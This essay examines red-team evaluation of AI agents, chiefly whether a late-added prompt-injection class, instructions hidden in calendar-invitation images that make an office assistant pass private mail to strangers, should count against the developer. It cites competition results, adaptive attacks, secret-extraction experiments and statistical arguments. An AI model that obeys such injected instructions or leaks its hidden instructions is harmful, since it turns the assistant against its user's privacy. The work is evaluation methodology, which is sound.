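*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Attacks typed into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, and instructions hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time. A plan that listed only typed attacks would have left out the kind that succeeded more often. Participants chose their own attacks and targets, though, so the gap may partly reflect who tried which attacks on which models.

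The most exposed route can also differ between models. In the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that tool-using agents were more vulnerable on average (4.8%) than agents that operate a computer through its screen (3.1%). Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, was more vulnerable through the screen (16.2%) than through tools (8.9%). A list that ranked routes by the averages would have put the screen second, even though it was the more exposed route for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

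*AutoPI* (2026) argues that robustness depends on the worst case, so an evaluation that omits a technique can overstate robustness, however adaptive it is within the techniques it includes. The experiments in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) were highly adaptive but covered only attacks typed by a user. The team acknowledge that these experiments would not have found ShadowPrompt, a vulnerability reported in March 2026. It let a malicious web page inject instructions into Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome as soon as the user visited the page.

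The choice of goals and settings can matter as much as the attack route. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) ran the same standard attacker against the same standard defender 50 times in each of 21 held-out scenarios. The attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and never in three others. The same system could therefore appear to fail most of the time or not at all, depending on which scenarios were on the list.

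None of these studies measures how often an unlisted class is as damaging as the calendar attack. They give an evaluator good reason to look beyond the list, but the evidence for letting testers adapt within the agreed classes is much stronger.

### Defences that held, and attacks that failed

The third premise is qualified with "often" because some defences have survived adaptive attack or come close. The clearest claim of success is in the study by Deep and colleagues. They hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them, with ten attacks per round. After 25 rounds, none of the eight configurations with a defence had failed completely. Five of them did in later rounds, the first after 39 rounds and the last after 277. An evaluation limited to 250 attacks, slightly more than the office assistant faces in each class, would have missed all five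 failures.

An output filter, ordinary program code that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions, had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks, whether used alone or with the other defences. But the program that scored the attacks searched for leaks in much the same way. If the model had encoded a secret, the filter could have let it pass and the scorer could have recorded no leak. The filter may well be good, but these attacks can't show that it stops disguised leaks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this blind spot in the scoring. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells testing of this kind, and the paper recommends its product.

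"Plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL limit what injected text can do. They choose their actions before reading any outside material, so an instruction hidden in an email can't add another action. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks and make the system noticeably less useful. Their 12 defences are therefore not a fair sample of everything a developer could build. For an assistant with this design, a fixed list of injected commands might be much less misleading, but it could still miss attacks that need no extra action, such as slanting the summary of a supplier's bid.

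The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is also smaller in some studies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average attack success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks therefore don't always raise the success rate from almost nothing to above 90%, but a doubling would still be enough to change many pass-or-fail decisions.

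Resisting attacks can also make a system less useful. *PISmith* (2026) tested eight defences with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning and found that the best of them couldn't both stay useful in normal operation and resist adaptive attacks. PIGuard showed the same trade-off.

Sometimes a defence appears to hold because the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026) tested the defence of the same name against the PISmith attacker, which scored zero throughout in most set-ups. The attacker had no partial successes to learn from, so it never improved. The paper does not present these runs as a sign of robustness, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". An evaluator who tries a new attack class late and stops when it fails should not treat that failure as evidence of robustness either.

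### Whether open testing can still tell systems apart

A developer could accept all this evidence and use it to argue against the evaluator. If every system breaks under enough effort, every product will eventually fail a search with no fixed list, and a buyer learns nothing from the result.

The 2025 competition appears to support the developer. Zou and colleagues report that participants elicited every target misbehaviour from all 22 models. The organisers then ran 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. With one query per target behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 queries, most models failed on nearly all the behaviours. A test that records only whether anyone ever succeeded would give all these models the same result.

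Success rates in the 2026 competition still ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded on all 37 scored harmful behaviours with Gemini 2.5 Pro and on 13 with Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that the models "differed sharply" and that such comparisons can help users choose between them.

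Uneven effort doesn't seem to explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Opus about 12,000, but that difference can't produce a 17-fold gap in success rates. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. The count of 13 behaviours is less certain, because successes on each model kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so more attempts on Opus might have succeeded on some of the other 24. The organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that some normally place around their models, so all of these rates describe models without them.

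After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models, including two new ones. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. An evaluator who built a fixed list from the Qwen attacks would therefore have given Opus a perfect score, even though participants had already found dozens of attacks that worked on it. Testers have to attack a strong system, or one about as strong, to find its weaknesses.

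Kurakin and colleagues show how the attacker's strength affects what a comparison can reveal. The table gives the share of their 100 scenarios in which each model resisted:

| Target | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 queries | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 queries | Stronger attacker, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
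| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Even the strongest attack in the table leaves a wide gap between the best model and the rest, so the models don't all break equally. But the developer's objection has some merit at the bottom of the table, where four models score 1% and can't be told apart. A weak attack can't separate models at the top, since it gave Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score and would have given the same score to any better model.

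Systems that all fail eventually can also differ in how much effort it takes to break them. In the AgentDojo runs, the search typically needed 13 queries to beat the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 to beat GPT-5 Mini, counting only the scenarios where it succeeded. Deep and colleagues extracted all three secrets from every model they compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. However, each model attacked itself, so Claude may have held out longer because it defends well or because it is a reluctant or unskilled attacker.

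Open testing can therefore distinguish between systems, provided each faces attackers of similar strength and knowledge for a similar time. Late changes can make the comparison unfair even when nobody adds an attack. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, after participants had time to learn what worked on the other models. Zou and colleagues caution that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

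## What a late addition does to the results

In the office assistant's evaluation, 6 of the 600 planned attacks succeeded, or 1%. Suppose the evaluator tested a rival product two months earlier on the same three classes, and 12 of 600 attacks succeeded, or 2%. A buyer comparing the two would prefer the office assistant. If the evaluator then adds the 100 calendar attacks to the office assistant's total, the result becomes 36 successes in 700 attempts, or 5.1%, and the ranking reverses, even though nobody has tested the rival with calendar attacks.

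### Pooling the new class with the old ones

| | Planned attacks | Calendar attacks | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 6 of 600 (1%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 36 of 700 (5.1%) |
| Rival | 12 of 600 (2%) | Not tested | 12 of 600 (2%) |

A pooled rate is an average of the class rates, weighted by the number of attempts in each:

(600/700 × 1%) + (100/700 × 30%) = 5.1%

The weights depend on how the tester spent week three, not on how often real attackers use calendars. If calendar attacks keep succeeding 30% of the time, the ranking flips at about the 22nd calendar attempt, and 600 calendar attempts would raise the pooled rate to 15.5%, even though the assistant has not changed.

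The rival might do better or worse on calendar attacks. If it let through 24 of 100, the two products would be level at 36 in 700. If it let through more, the office assistant would be ahead again. The 5.1% and the 2% are estimates of different quantities, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two estimates can be meaningfully compared only if the quantities they estimate can be.

A careful evaluator would have called the assistant's lead tentative even before the calendar attack came up. If both products had a true success rate of 1.5%, chance alone would separate them by six or more successes in about one comparison in five.

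A new class can also upset the scoring. Suppose the judge recognises a share *t* of real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of failures as successes. If the true success rate is *a*, the expected measured rate is:

*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*)

If the judge catches 90% of real successes but also raises a false alarm on 15% of failures, a true success rate of 20% will be measured as 30%. The evaluator may have checked the judge on emails and web pages but not on images. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work in which certain muddled replies triggered false alarms from common judges, and they suspect that attacks built on nonsense text produce more of these replies. Here one person could correct the judge's errors by reading all 100 calendar transcripts, which would take a day or so.

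### Best of many tries against one

Published research contains the same fault. In jailbreak tests on Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues compared the best of 392 responses from their own method (a success rate of 0.89) with a single response from another method (0.31). Their method, Generation Exploitation, left each harmful request unchanged and collected 8 responses under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model then picked the most promising one. The other method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, took 500 steps to refine a string of characters to add to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a closer comparison would have let Greedy Coordinate Gradient choose its best result from 392 of its 500 intermediate strings.

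The advantage grows quickly with the number of tries. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, that chance is 10% after 10 tries and 63% after 100.

The formula gives every request the same chance of success, but *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful request its own, which is more realistic and can change the result considerably. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect when they reran Huang and colleagues' experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 climbed as the temperature rose. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost no chance of success gained a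 small one, which was often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

Adding classes works much like adding tries. The office assistant fails if more than 4 of the 200 attacks in any class succeed. Suppose its true rate is 1% in every class, comfortably below the 2% mark. Bad luck will still push it over the mark in about 5% of classes, and the risk grows with each class that the testers add:

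| Classes tested, 200 attacks each | Chance of failing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 20 | 65% |

But luck can't explain the calendar result. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of 30 or more successes in 100 independent attempts would be less than one in a trillion trillion, so it would hardly matter how many other classes the tester had tried first. Luck could easily explain a late class with 3 successes in 100. A system with a true rate of 1% produces 3 or more successes about 8% of the time, so a tester who tried twenty such classes would have an 81% chance of finding at least one to report.

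### Choosing what to add after seeing the results

A tester who keeps adding attack classes until an attack succeeds, and reports only that success, makes the system look worse than it is. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) identifies optional stopping, outcome switching and selective reporting as habits that inflated false positives in research on human subjects, and argues that all three have counterparts in experiments on AI agents.

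Optional stopping means deciding when to stop by looking at the results so far, and it can distort the result for a single attack class. Suppose the true success rate is 1% and the tester looks after 20 attempts. There is an 18% chance of at least one success by then, which would give a measured rate of 5% or more, and a tester who stopped there would fail the class. A tester who always completed the planned 200 attempts would fail it about 5% of the time.

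Testers can also overestimate an attack's success rate by measuring it on the tasks they used to develop it. Suppose a tester tries 40 wordings on the same 20 tasks, and each wording has a true success rate of 10%. There is an 83% chance that the best of the 40 will succeed on at least 5 of the 20 tasks, or 25%. On 20 fresh tasks, that wording would succeed on an average of 2. CAISI's held-out tasks guard against this error. The calendar tester's 30% is too high if the tester tuned the images on the same tasks used for scoring, and too low if the 100 attempts include early, clumsy versions of the attack.

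Developers can be selective too. If the parties pool every attempt and set no limits on additions, the company could propose another 1,200 attacks of a kind that its assistant always blocks. The total would become 36 successful attacks in 1,900 attempts, or 1.9%, and the assistant would again rank ahead of its rival.

### Pre-registration and dated amendments

Researchers in other fields limit this freedom by pre-registering their plans, usually with an independent registry. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes prediction, which new data could prove wrong, from "postdiction", which explains data the researcher has already seen. Science needs both, but problems arise when researchers present postdiction as prediction. A registered plan also lets readers know how many tests the researchers ran, which matters because a result that would be striking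 from a single test means much less if it is the best of 20 or 200.

The agreement between the company and the evaluator is a private version of a pre-registered plan. Formal pre-registration is "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety. In that study, the choice of scoring method alone was enough to create or reverse an apparent finding.

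Pre-registration allows for changes. Nosek and colleagues describe a researcher who plans to observe 100 infants but recruits only 60, some of whom fall asleep. If she hasn't seen the outcomes, she can record a change to the plan without weakening the test. If she has seen them, the risk of bias is greater, but readers can judge how much the change matters if they have the old plan, the new one and her reasons.

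The Center for Open Science, a non-profit where three of the paper's four authors work, let researchers in one of its programmes file a new plan at any time until they began analysing their data. Even calculating an average counted as analysis. The Center recommends that researchers keep the original plan, link to it, and say what they changed and why. Once analysis has begun, it advises them to label any new analysis exploratory and still report the planned ones.

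By that standard, an amendment comes too late for the first 100 calendar attempts, because the tester has already counted the successes. It can still apply to the next batch if the evaluator writes down the goals, images, judge and number of attempts before sending new invitations. This would give a fair estimate of how often that attack works on the office assistant, but it wouldn't fix the pooled rate, because the class was added only after this assistant had failed it. Sending the same invitations to the rival would help, but the comparison would still be lopsided, because the tester found the attack by probing the office assistant and nobody has probed the rival as hard for its own weaknesses.

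Two recent papers give examples of careful amendments, although neither concerns red-teaming. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026), a study of language-model training, had two written protocols and nine amendments, each written before the model requests it governed. Computer records show that the third amendment was written at 00:52:36 on 31 October, the new test items were created 14 seconds later, and the first evaluation request was sent more than an hour after that. The amendment's heading wrongly gives the time as 01:30. The paper discloses this discrepancy, which is a good reason to rely on automatic records rather than times that people type in.

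The protocol in the other paper, *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026), requires every amendment to state whether the person proposing it had seen the relevant results. If so, the researchers must report the results under both the old rule and the new one. For the office assistant, they would print 1% and 5.1% side by side and explain the difference, so that a reader could at least see what the addition had done.

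*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) presents a reporting framework based on 730 items from 52 papers on AI evaluation. Its checklist includes questions about which analysis plans, thresholds and decision rules the evaluators set in advance, and "what deviations are allowed or documented?" Other questions cover the timing and justification of changes, optional stopping, multiple comparisons, and revisions to test items after some have been set aside. The parties could use the plan itself to answer the question about deviations, before either side knows which answer would suit it. But "allowed" and "documented" are different standards, since an evaluator can document a change that the plan forbids. Reuel and colleagues also left commitments made before a run out of the cards they have built, on the grounds that published documents rarely contain them, and rely on separate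 pre-registration systems to hold them.

Researchers can register a plan and still depart from it. *Comparing dream to reality* checked 27 pre-registered psychology studies and found that all but two had departed from their plans. Only one of the 27 had fully disclosed its departures. The paper doesn't treat departures as misconduct, because following a bad plan can produce a bad study. Willroth and Atherton (2024) write that researchers have no standard way to report departures or judge their effect on the results. Nosek and colleagues concede that the evidence for pre-registration is mostly theoretical and correlational, with too few experiments to show that it makes findings more reproducible.

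Some methodologists dispute the theory as well. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* replies to Nosek and colleagues, arguing that valid statistical inference doesn't require pre-registration and that pre-registration can even harm it. In a red-team evaluation, complete logs could serve some of the same purpose as pre-registration. If the evaluator lists every class the testers tried, including those that turned up nothing, readers can take into account how many were tried. Nineteen unsuccessful classes would cast serious doubt on a twentieth that succeeded in 3 of 100 attempts, but hardly any doubt on one that succeeded in 30.

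### A weakness exists whenever someone finds it

The objections so far apply to rates and comparisons, not to claims that an attack is possible. One genuine success proves that an outsider can make this assistant pass on private mail by hiding an instruction in a calendar invitation. It doesn't matter whether the tester found the attack in week one or week three, by luck or after nineteen failures. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such existence proofs from their criticism of success rates.

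A second success in a fresh session helps to rule out a judge's false alarm, a misread log or a setting left over from an earlier test. The attack doesn't have to work every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts counting an attack as successful if any try works with counting it only if every try works. An attack with a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of working at least once in five tries, but only a 0.2% chance of working in all five. The stricter count is useful for measuring how consistent an attack is, but using it to test whether an attack works at all would reject one that a criminal with a long mailing list could still use.

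What people want to conclude from the calendar attack therefore determines what they need:

| Claim | What it takes to support it | Does it need a plan fixed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness exists | A success that someone has reproduced | No |
| This attack works about 30% of the time | Fresh attempts, with the attack, cases and judge already settled | Yes, for those attempts |
| The assistant is less secure than its rival | The same classes, effort and scoring for both | Yes |
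| The assistant fails the 2% mark | A class, a number of attempts and a mark chosen before the results | Yes |

Even a rule that no attack may succeed has to fix the amount of testing in advance to be fair, because that amount largely decides which systems pass. A system that lets through 1% of attacks has an 82% chance of passing a test of 20 attempts and a 0.2% chance of passing one of 600.

### How much one result should change a decision

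A buyer can't tell how worried to be just from knowing that a weakness exists. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate how far a single result should shift someone's opinion. The paper is a preprint by one author at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. Kaur assumes the harm rates instead of measuring them, but claims no new mathematics, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

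The method compares two hypotheses. Either the system is unsafe and gives harmful responses to a share *u* of test prompts, or it is acceptable and does so for a smaller share *v*. The evidence in a result is its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing that result from an unsafe system divided by the probability of seeing it from an acceptable one. A ratio above 1 counts against the system, a ratio below 1 counts in its favour, and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence at all. For *n* independent prompts, the ratios are:

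No harmful responses: [(1 − *u*)/(1 − *v*)]^*n*

Exactly one harmful response: (*u*/*v*) × [(1 − *u*)/(1 − *v*)]^(*n* − 1)

One row of Kaur's results uses 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test set, with *u* at 0.1% and *v* at 0.05%. Recomputing that row reproduces the published figures. The last column gives the evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds that the system is unsafe.

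| Result | Probability if unsafe | Probability if acceptable | Likelihood ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful responses | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 0.375 bits in the system's favour |
| One harmful response | 30.9% | 20.1% | 1.54 | 0.625 bits against it |

Someone who began with even odds that the system is unsafe would put the chance at about 44% after the clean result, or 61% after the single failure. The failure provides 1.7 times as much evidence as the clean result, but neither should settle whether the system is safe.

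The balance shifts when harm is more common. With *u* at 1% and *v* at 0.5%, a clean result carries 3.8 bits of evidence and a single failure 2.8. Kaur concludes that for a test of this size, a clean result is the stronger evidence whenever *u* is above about 0.13%. At 1%, however, an unsafe system would produce about five harmful responses in 520, so a single one is also evidence in the system's favour, as Kaur acknowledges. A single failure counts against the system and still carries less evidence than a clean result only when *u* is between roughly 0.13% and 0.27%.

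These calculations concern harm rates. Kaur treats a reproduced failure separately, as evidence about whether the system can produce the harmful output at all. If the testing procedure would wrongly report such a failure 1% of the time, a reproduced failure multiplies by 100 the odds that the system can produce the output. A clean result barely changes those odds, because a system that rarely fails will usually produce one too. Kaur warns against comparing the factor of 100 with the 0.77 in the table, because they measure different things.

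An attack is a useful test only if it succeeds more often against unsafe systems than against acceptable ones. Let *q*₁ be the chance that it breaks an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If both are 90%, neither a success nor a failure helps to tell the two kinds of system apart. If *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 10%, a single failure provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the system is acceptable. A success multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by *q*₁/*q*₀, which is 9 at those rates but only 1.06 when the rates are 90% and 85%.

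If nearly every office assistant obeys instructions in calendar images, the calendar attack does little to help a buyer choose between them, but the weakness is still real. A buyer who needs an assistant that no outsider can turn against its user should regard any assistant that obeys such instructions as unsafe, even if every assistant on the market does. By that standard, an acceptable assistant almost never obeys them, so *q*₀ is close to zero and one success is strong evidence that an assistant is unsafe. The evaluator therefore has to say which two kinds of system the attack is meant to separate. Measuring *q*₁ also requires a reference system already known to have the weakness, and *q*₀ is even harder to estimate. Kaur's figures for the two rates are illustrations.

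Late classes in which every attack fails need the same care. If all 100 calendar attacks had failed, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate was below about 3%, which isn't enough to show that the assistant meets the 2% standard. Showing that would take 149 failures in a row.

All of this assumes that the attempts are approximately independent, and attacks often aren't. Prompts built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 of them may carry much less information than 100 independent attempts. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If the tester used four images 25 times each, the 100 attempts would be equivalent to about 29 independent ones with a correlation of 0.1, or about 8 with a correlation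 of 0.5.

Probes in an adaptive attack are even less independent. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, shaping each one based on the last, has run only one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different tester, or at least with nothing carried over from the first. If the calendar tester refined the images along the way, the 30 successes in 100 come from a single successful campaign. That is enough to show that the weakness exists, but a poor basis for estimating how often another attacker would find and exploit it.

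## What fairness to the developer requires

The calendar attack is good evidence that an outsider can turn the office assistant against its user. The company could accept this and still object that counting the attack against the assistant is unfair, because it wasn't in the agreed plan. Whether the company is right depends on what it means by "unfair", since a late attack can be unfair in one sense but not in another.

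### Five demands

A developer who asks for fairness may want any of five things: notice of what the system must do, the same treatment as competitors, tests that are relevant to its claims, a chance to respond and fix problems, and consequences proportionate to the finding.

Notice means that the developer knows what its system must do before anyone judges the system. The company knew that strangers must not be able to make its assistant pass on private mail, because testers were looking for that failure when they hid instructions in emails and web pages. It didn't know that a stranger might do this with an image in a calendar invitation. Most of the dispute is about whether the company was entitled to know that too.

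Adding an attack class late can easily result in unequal treatment. The rival product has never faced the calendar attack, and adding the attack to one product's total reversed the ranking. Even if nobody compared the two products, failing the office assistant could be unequal, because the rival may have gone on sale after a test with only three attack classes. The evaluator can treat the companies equally by trying the attack on both products or ignoring it for both, but ignoring it may leave both products' users exposed.

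An attack's relevance depends on what the company has said about its product. If the company promises only to block instructions hidden in emails and web pages, the calendar attack doesn't contradict that promise. But if it promises that no outsider can make the assistant leak private mail, one reproduced success proves it wrong, no matter when the tester found the attack. It is fair to hold the company to the broader promise because the company chose the wording.

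A late finding leaves less time for a reply but doesn't rule one out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Under their proposal, a company could correct factual errors in draft findings, add context that the auditors missed, and respond to preliminary conclusions, with its responses on record. Repair is harder to arrange because the company needs to see the attack to fix the weakness, but once it has the images, it can train the assistant to refuse those images and little else. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to train on test material without the auditor's consent. This promise protects the test but could slow the repair.

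Whether a penalty is proportionate has little to do with when the attack class was added. Suppose failing any class led to a one-year ban on sales. That might be too harsh if the company could remove the weakness by stopping the assistant from reading images in invitations, but it would be just as harsh if the attack had been on the list from the start. Adding a class late matters only if it weakens the evidence, for example because the tester had no time to repeat the attack on fresh cases.

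### The argument for exclusion

The company's best argument for ignoring the calendar result appeals to notice:

1. A result may count against a developer only if the developer knew the requirement in advance.
2. The late attack class wasn't in the plan.
3. A result from that class therefore may not count against the developer.

Carmakers have made similar arguments. In 2009 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that US car insurers fund, reported poor crash test results for the tiny Smart car. According to Autoblog's *Smart USA responds to IIHS crash test results* (2009), Smart objected that the institute had devised a test that "no automaker has designed to", and claimed that the test represented only about 1% of real accidents.

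The first premise is reasonable, at least where "count against" means failing the developer. The second is true of every late class. But the first premise is about requirements and the second is about attacks, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A requirement describes what the system must or must not do, for example "The assistant does not send data to strangers because a document says so." An attack class is a method of testing whether the system meets a requirement. The tester in week three used a new method to test an old requirement. To exclude the result, the company must also assume that a developer doesn't know a requirement until it knows every method evaluators will use to test it.

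School and university exams are a counterexample to that premise. Students get the syllabus in advance but not the questions, and this is generally considered fair. Examiners withhold the questions because students who had them could memorise the answers without learning the subject. Similarly, the studies of adaptive attacks found defences that hold only against known attacks.

The company could reply that a red-team evaluation isn't much like a written exam, where all the candidates answer the same questions and the examiners write them before seeing anyone's work. The calendar tester was probing one assistant and adjusting to what it did, which is closer to an oral exam, where the examiner can follow a weak answer with a harder question. An oral exam is a fair way to find out whether one candidate knows the subject, but a much worse way to rank two candidates who had different examiners.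 The calendar attack is therefore more of a problem for the ranking than for judging whether the assistant is safe.

The company has a better point about the pass mark. It accepted a limit of 2% with three particular attack classes in mind, and images may be harder to defend against than text. Exam boards make a similar adjustment when they move a grade boundary after an unusually difficult paper. If the calendar attack had succeeded 3% of the time, the company could reasonably say it had notice of the requirement but not of how strictly the evaluator would apply it to images. At 30%, the assistant would fail under almost any pass mark the parties might have chosen.

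A requirement can also be too vague to give the developer notice of what counts as a failure. If the plan said only that the assistant must be "secure", an evaluator could call nearly anything a failure. One test is whether a competent engineer at the company, shown the result but not the attack, would have recognised it as a failure under the agreed wording. If the assistant had forwarded a payslip to a stranger, for example, the engineer would surely have recognised that as a failure.

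### Where the objection holds

Now suppose the tester had made the assistant slant its summary of a supplier's bid. This new goal adds a requirement that summaries be impartial, which nobody had told the company about. The company is like a student given an exam question from next year's syllabus, so its argument for exclusion works.

The same argument applies when the attacker is stronger than the parties agreed. If a tester succeeds only with a leaked copy of the developer's standing instructions, or after three extra weeks of work, the assistant may still do everything the company promised.

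The calendar attack is a borderline case if the contract says that the attacker can place instructions "in emails and web pages only". The invitation is then outside the agreed routes, so the company may have a good legal case for excluding it. But the company's complaint that it lacked notice is weak, because an attacker needs no more capability to send an invitation than to send an email.

Even where the objection holds, it only protects the developer from failing the agreed test. The evaluator can still report the slanted summary, and a buyer who uses the assistant to compare bids would want to know about it. Whoever decides on release can also hold the product back, provided they say it is because the newly discovered risk is too great. The stated reason matters because a contract may penalize failing the agreed test but not a delay to deal with a new risk.

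### A new crash test for finished cars

The insurance institute's later tests show what can happen when an evaluator keeps the requirement but changes the method. By 2012 nearly every new car did well in the institute's "moderate overlap" test, in which 40% of the car's front hits a barrier, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* describes an earlier study of frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good moderate-overlap ratings. About a quarter were "small overlap" crashes, in which only a front corner of the car hits something, such as a tree or another vehicle.

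The institute therefore added a test in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Claims Journal (2012) reports the first results, for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars from that model year. Two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal, and four poor, including the Mercedes C-Class. *Mercedes Responds to C-Class's Poor Crash Rating*, on the Mercedes enthusiast site MBWorld, quotes the company's head of accident research, who objected that the test didn't match real accidents. But the study of serious crashes suggests that the institute had good grounds for adding the test.

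The institute published the new ratings straight away but phased in their effect on its awards. IIHS's *Safety gains ground* (2014) explains that for 2013, a car could earn the basic award with good ratings in the four older tests, whatever its rating in the new small-overlap test. The new rating counted only towards a higher award, Top Safety Pick+, which 13 vehicles earned at the start of that award year. By the 2015 awards, a car needed a good or acceptable small-overlap rating for either award.

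Carmakers could also respond to a bad result. In the first small-overlap test of the 2015 Kia Sedona, the driver's door opened and the vehicle did poorly. The institute had unlocked the doors because drivers could turn off the automatic locking. Kia removed that option and planned to update the Sedonas it had already built. The institute retested the car with the doors locked and rated it good.

By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles since the test began, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles earned a good rating afterwards. Then the institute crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings into the same kind of barrier on the passenger side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives provisional ratings:

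| Vehicle | Driver side | Passenger side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The barrier crushed the RAV4's passenger compartment up to 13 inches further on the passenger side than on the driver's side. The Forester looked the same on both sides even with its bumper cover off, but it did much worse on the passenger side.

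The institute's smaller set of passenger-side moderate-overlap tests suggests why. The CR-V and the RAV4 both did well enough in them for a good rating. Countries that drive on the left test that side of the car in moderate-overlap crashes, so carmakers who sell worldwide have a reason to strengthen both sides. Nobody else ran the small-overlap test, and the institute ran it only on the driver's side. So the RAV4 protected its front passenger well in moderate-overlap crashes but badly in small-overlap ones.

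The carmakers weren't necessarily cheating, since the institute admits that it encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if this let them improve more vehicles quickly. Every car has a driver, and many carry no passenger. Designing to a known test also helped people. Drivers of vehicles with good small-overlap ratings were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of those with poor ratings. But buyers who assumed that a good rating covered everyone in the front seats were sometimes wrong. The institute began rating the passenger side in 2017, and The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reports that the institute required a good or acceptable passenger-side rating for its top award in 2018.

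This precedent supports reporting a late result immediately and waiting before counting it toward a pass or fail. It gives less support to ranking by the calendar result, because the institute ran the same crash on every car it compared. The institute also had accident records showing how often the new type of crash hurt people, whereas the office assistant's evaluator doesn't yet know whether any real attacker has used calendar images. And carmakers could take years to redesign a car because nobody was deliberately looking for its weakest corner, as someone who wants to steal mail will do with the assistant.

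### What developers stand to lose

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI models, sets out developers' concerns in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It accepts that outside testing can be valuable but describes many practical limits. It doesn't complain that outside tests delay releases, but it leaves developers to decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should test.

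Release dates give the company one of its strongest objections to late additions. Suppose it has announced a launch for the week after the test ends. If any discovery can reopen the evaluation, the company can't plan the launch, and a rival with a less thorough evaluator can reach the market first. The company would then be worse off for having hired good testers and might hire weaker ones next time, which would make its users less safe.

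Adding an attack class late may raise costs. The Frontier Model Forum points out that testing by hand takes substantial time and resources, and that few people combine skill in testing models with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. A late class may need an expert whom neither party has budgeted for. It may also require more access to sensitive material. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, and to prove they can protect sensitive material before they get it. A tester brought in during week three to examine how the assistant reads images is one more person who could leak the company's designs.

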